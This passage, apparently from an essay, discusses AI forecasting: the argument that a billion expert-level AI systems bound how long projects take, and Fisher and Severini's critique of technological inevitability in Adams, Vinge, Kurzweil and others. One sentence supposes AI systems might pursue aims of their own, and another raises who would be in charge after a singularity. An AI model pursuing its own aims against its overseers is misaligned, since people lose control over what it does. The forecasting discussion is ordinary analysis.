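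The logic is sound but limited. If one group can complete a project, another group with the same equipment and at least the same abilities can complete it too, however it thinks. This sets an upper limit on how long the project should take. In the mouse brain example, AI proofreaders as good as people would still have to wait five years for the microscopes. Smarter systems might finish sooner, perhaps by inventing a faster microscope, but they shouldn't need longer.

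For this to work, "smarter" has to mean at least as good at everything the project requires, but AI doesn't always improve evenly. The newer models in the *TASTE* experiment were much better at programming than the older ones but no better at judging research proposals. Epoch AI's assumption covers "virtually all" mental tasks, and by Amdahl's law the few left over can greatly limit the overall speedup.

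Smarter systems might also need more computing power. If each needed a thousand times as much, there would be a million of them instead of a billion. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because their owners could keep using the older systems wherever those gave better value.

AI systems also won't necessarily do everything they can. A government might forbid a project or take the computers for a war, or the systems might pursue aims of their own. Knowing that a billion experts could build a device doesn't help us predict any of this, and cleverer systems may make it harder to predict.

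Sceptics can't reverse the argument, because smarter systems might develop nanotechnology even if a billion expert-level ones couldn't. Epoch AI thinks a negative result would still be useful, because the two sides could then argue about which particular abilities would make the difference. The gap is more serious for forecasts that something will stay as it is. A bank whose security could withstand a billion attackers as good as the best human hackers might still be vulnerable to better ones. The minimum argument gets past Vinge's wall on the question of the least that people or machines could build, but it doesn't help predict who would be in charge afterwards or what they would want.

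The starting estimate is uncertain too, since nobody has seen a billion experts at work. The world has roughly ten million researchers of all kinds. Extrapolating to a hundred times that number is less of a leap than extrapolating to superhuman intelligence, but it still requires guessing how much of the extra effort would be duplicated or spent waiting for experiments.

### Does technology have a direction?

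Forecasters sometimes assume that technology is heading toward a particular outcome, which settles the main question before they choose a method. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace this assumption through more than a century of predictions. They argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly disputes about history.

Their earliest example is the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed that coal output kept doubling and in 1904 proposed a general law of acceleration. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 Vinge was more certain that a singularity would come than of how it would happen, and said the details were not important. Kurzweil traced a single curve of increasing order from the Big Bang to the 2040s and called the singularity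 humanity's destiny.

Fisher and Severini find the same habit in more cautious writers. They argue that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, treats technology in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* as a single force that advances by its own logic, whatever people decide, though he doesn't claim that the universe has a purpose. Many technologies have not developed that way. Airlines carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, then stopped because the flights were noisy and expensive.

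Sceptics can make the same mistake with a different curve. The physicist Theodore Modis has argued for decades that growth that looks exponential is the first half of an S-curve and will level off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent and still rising. An S-curve is a sensible choice for a percentage, which can't exceed 100, but the early part of the curve doesn't show where the top will be.

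Fisher and Severini offer three possibilities instead of a fixed direction. If new bottlenecks appear faster than people can overcome them, the result is stagnation. If they appear at about the same rate, the result is steady growth, and if they appear more slowly, it is a singularity. These possibilities resemble the cases in which $r$ is below, equal to or above 1. But Fisher and Severini stress that none of them has to be permanent, because a war or an economic crisis could move the world from one to another.

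Fisher and Severini's criticism is convincing against Adams and Kurzweil, whose predictions depended on history continuing along a curve. It applies much less to Good or Yudkowsky, who predicted a break with past trends once machines could improve themselves. Fisher and Severini say that anyone who expects a transformation must believe technology will keep progressing exponentially. But Good and Yudkowsky's feedback argument depends on a machine that can improve itself, and earlier technological progress matters mainly as evidence of how hard that machine is to build.

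They also cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and contrast it with the growth that believers in a transformation expect. The two are compatible, because if each researcher achieves half as much after 13 years but there are four times as many researchers, total output still doubles. Companies that can copy AI researchers could increase the number of researchers much faster than that.

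Fisher and Severini's last point is that a forecast about AI can affect its development, whereas an astronomer's forecast has no effect on a comet. Vinge expected people to do whatever it took to build superintelligent machines first, because the winner would gain so much. Someone who believes that such machines are inevitable has a strong reason to join the race, since a rival would win if they held back. If enough governments and companies believe the machines are inevitable, they may spend more money on building them and so bring them about.
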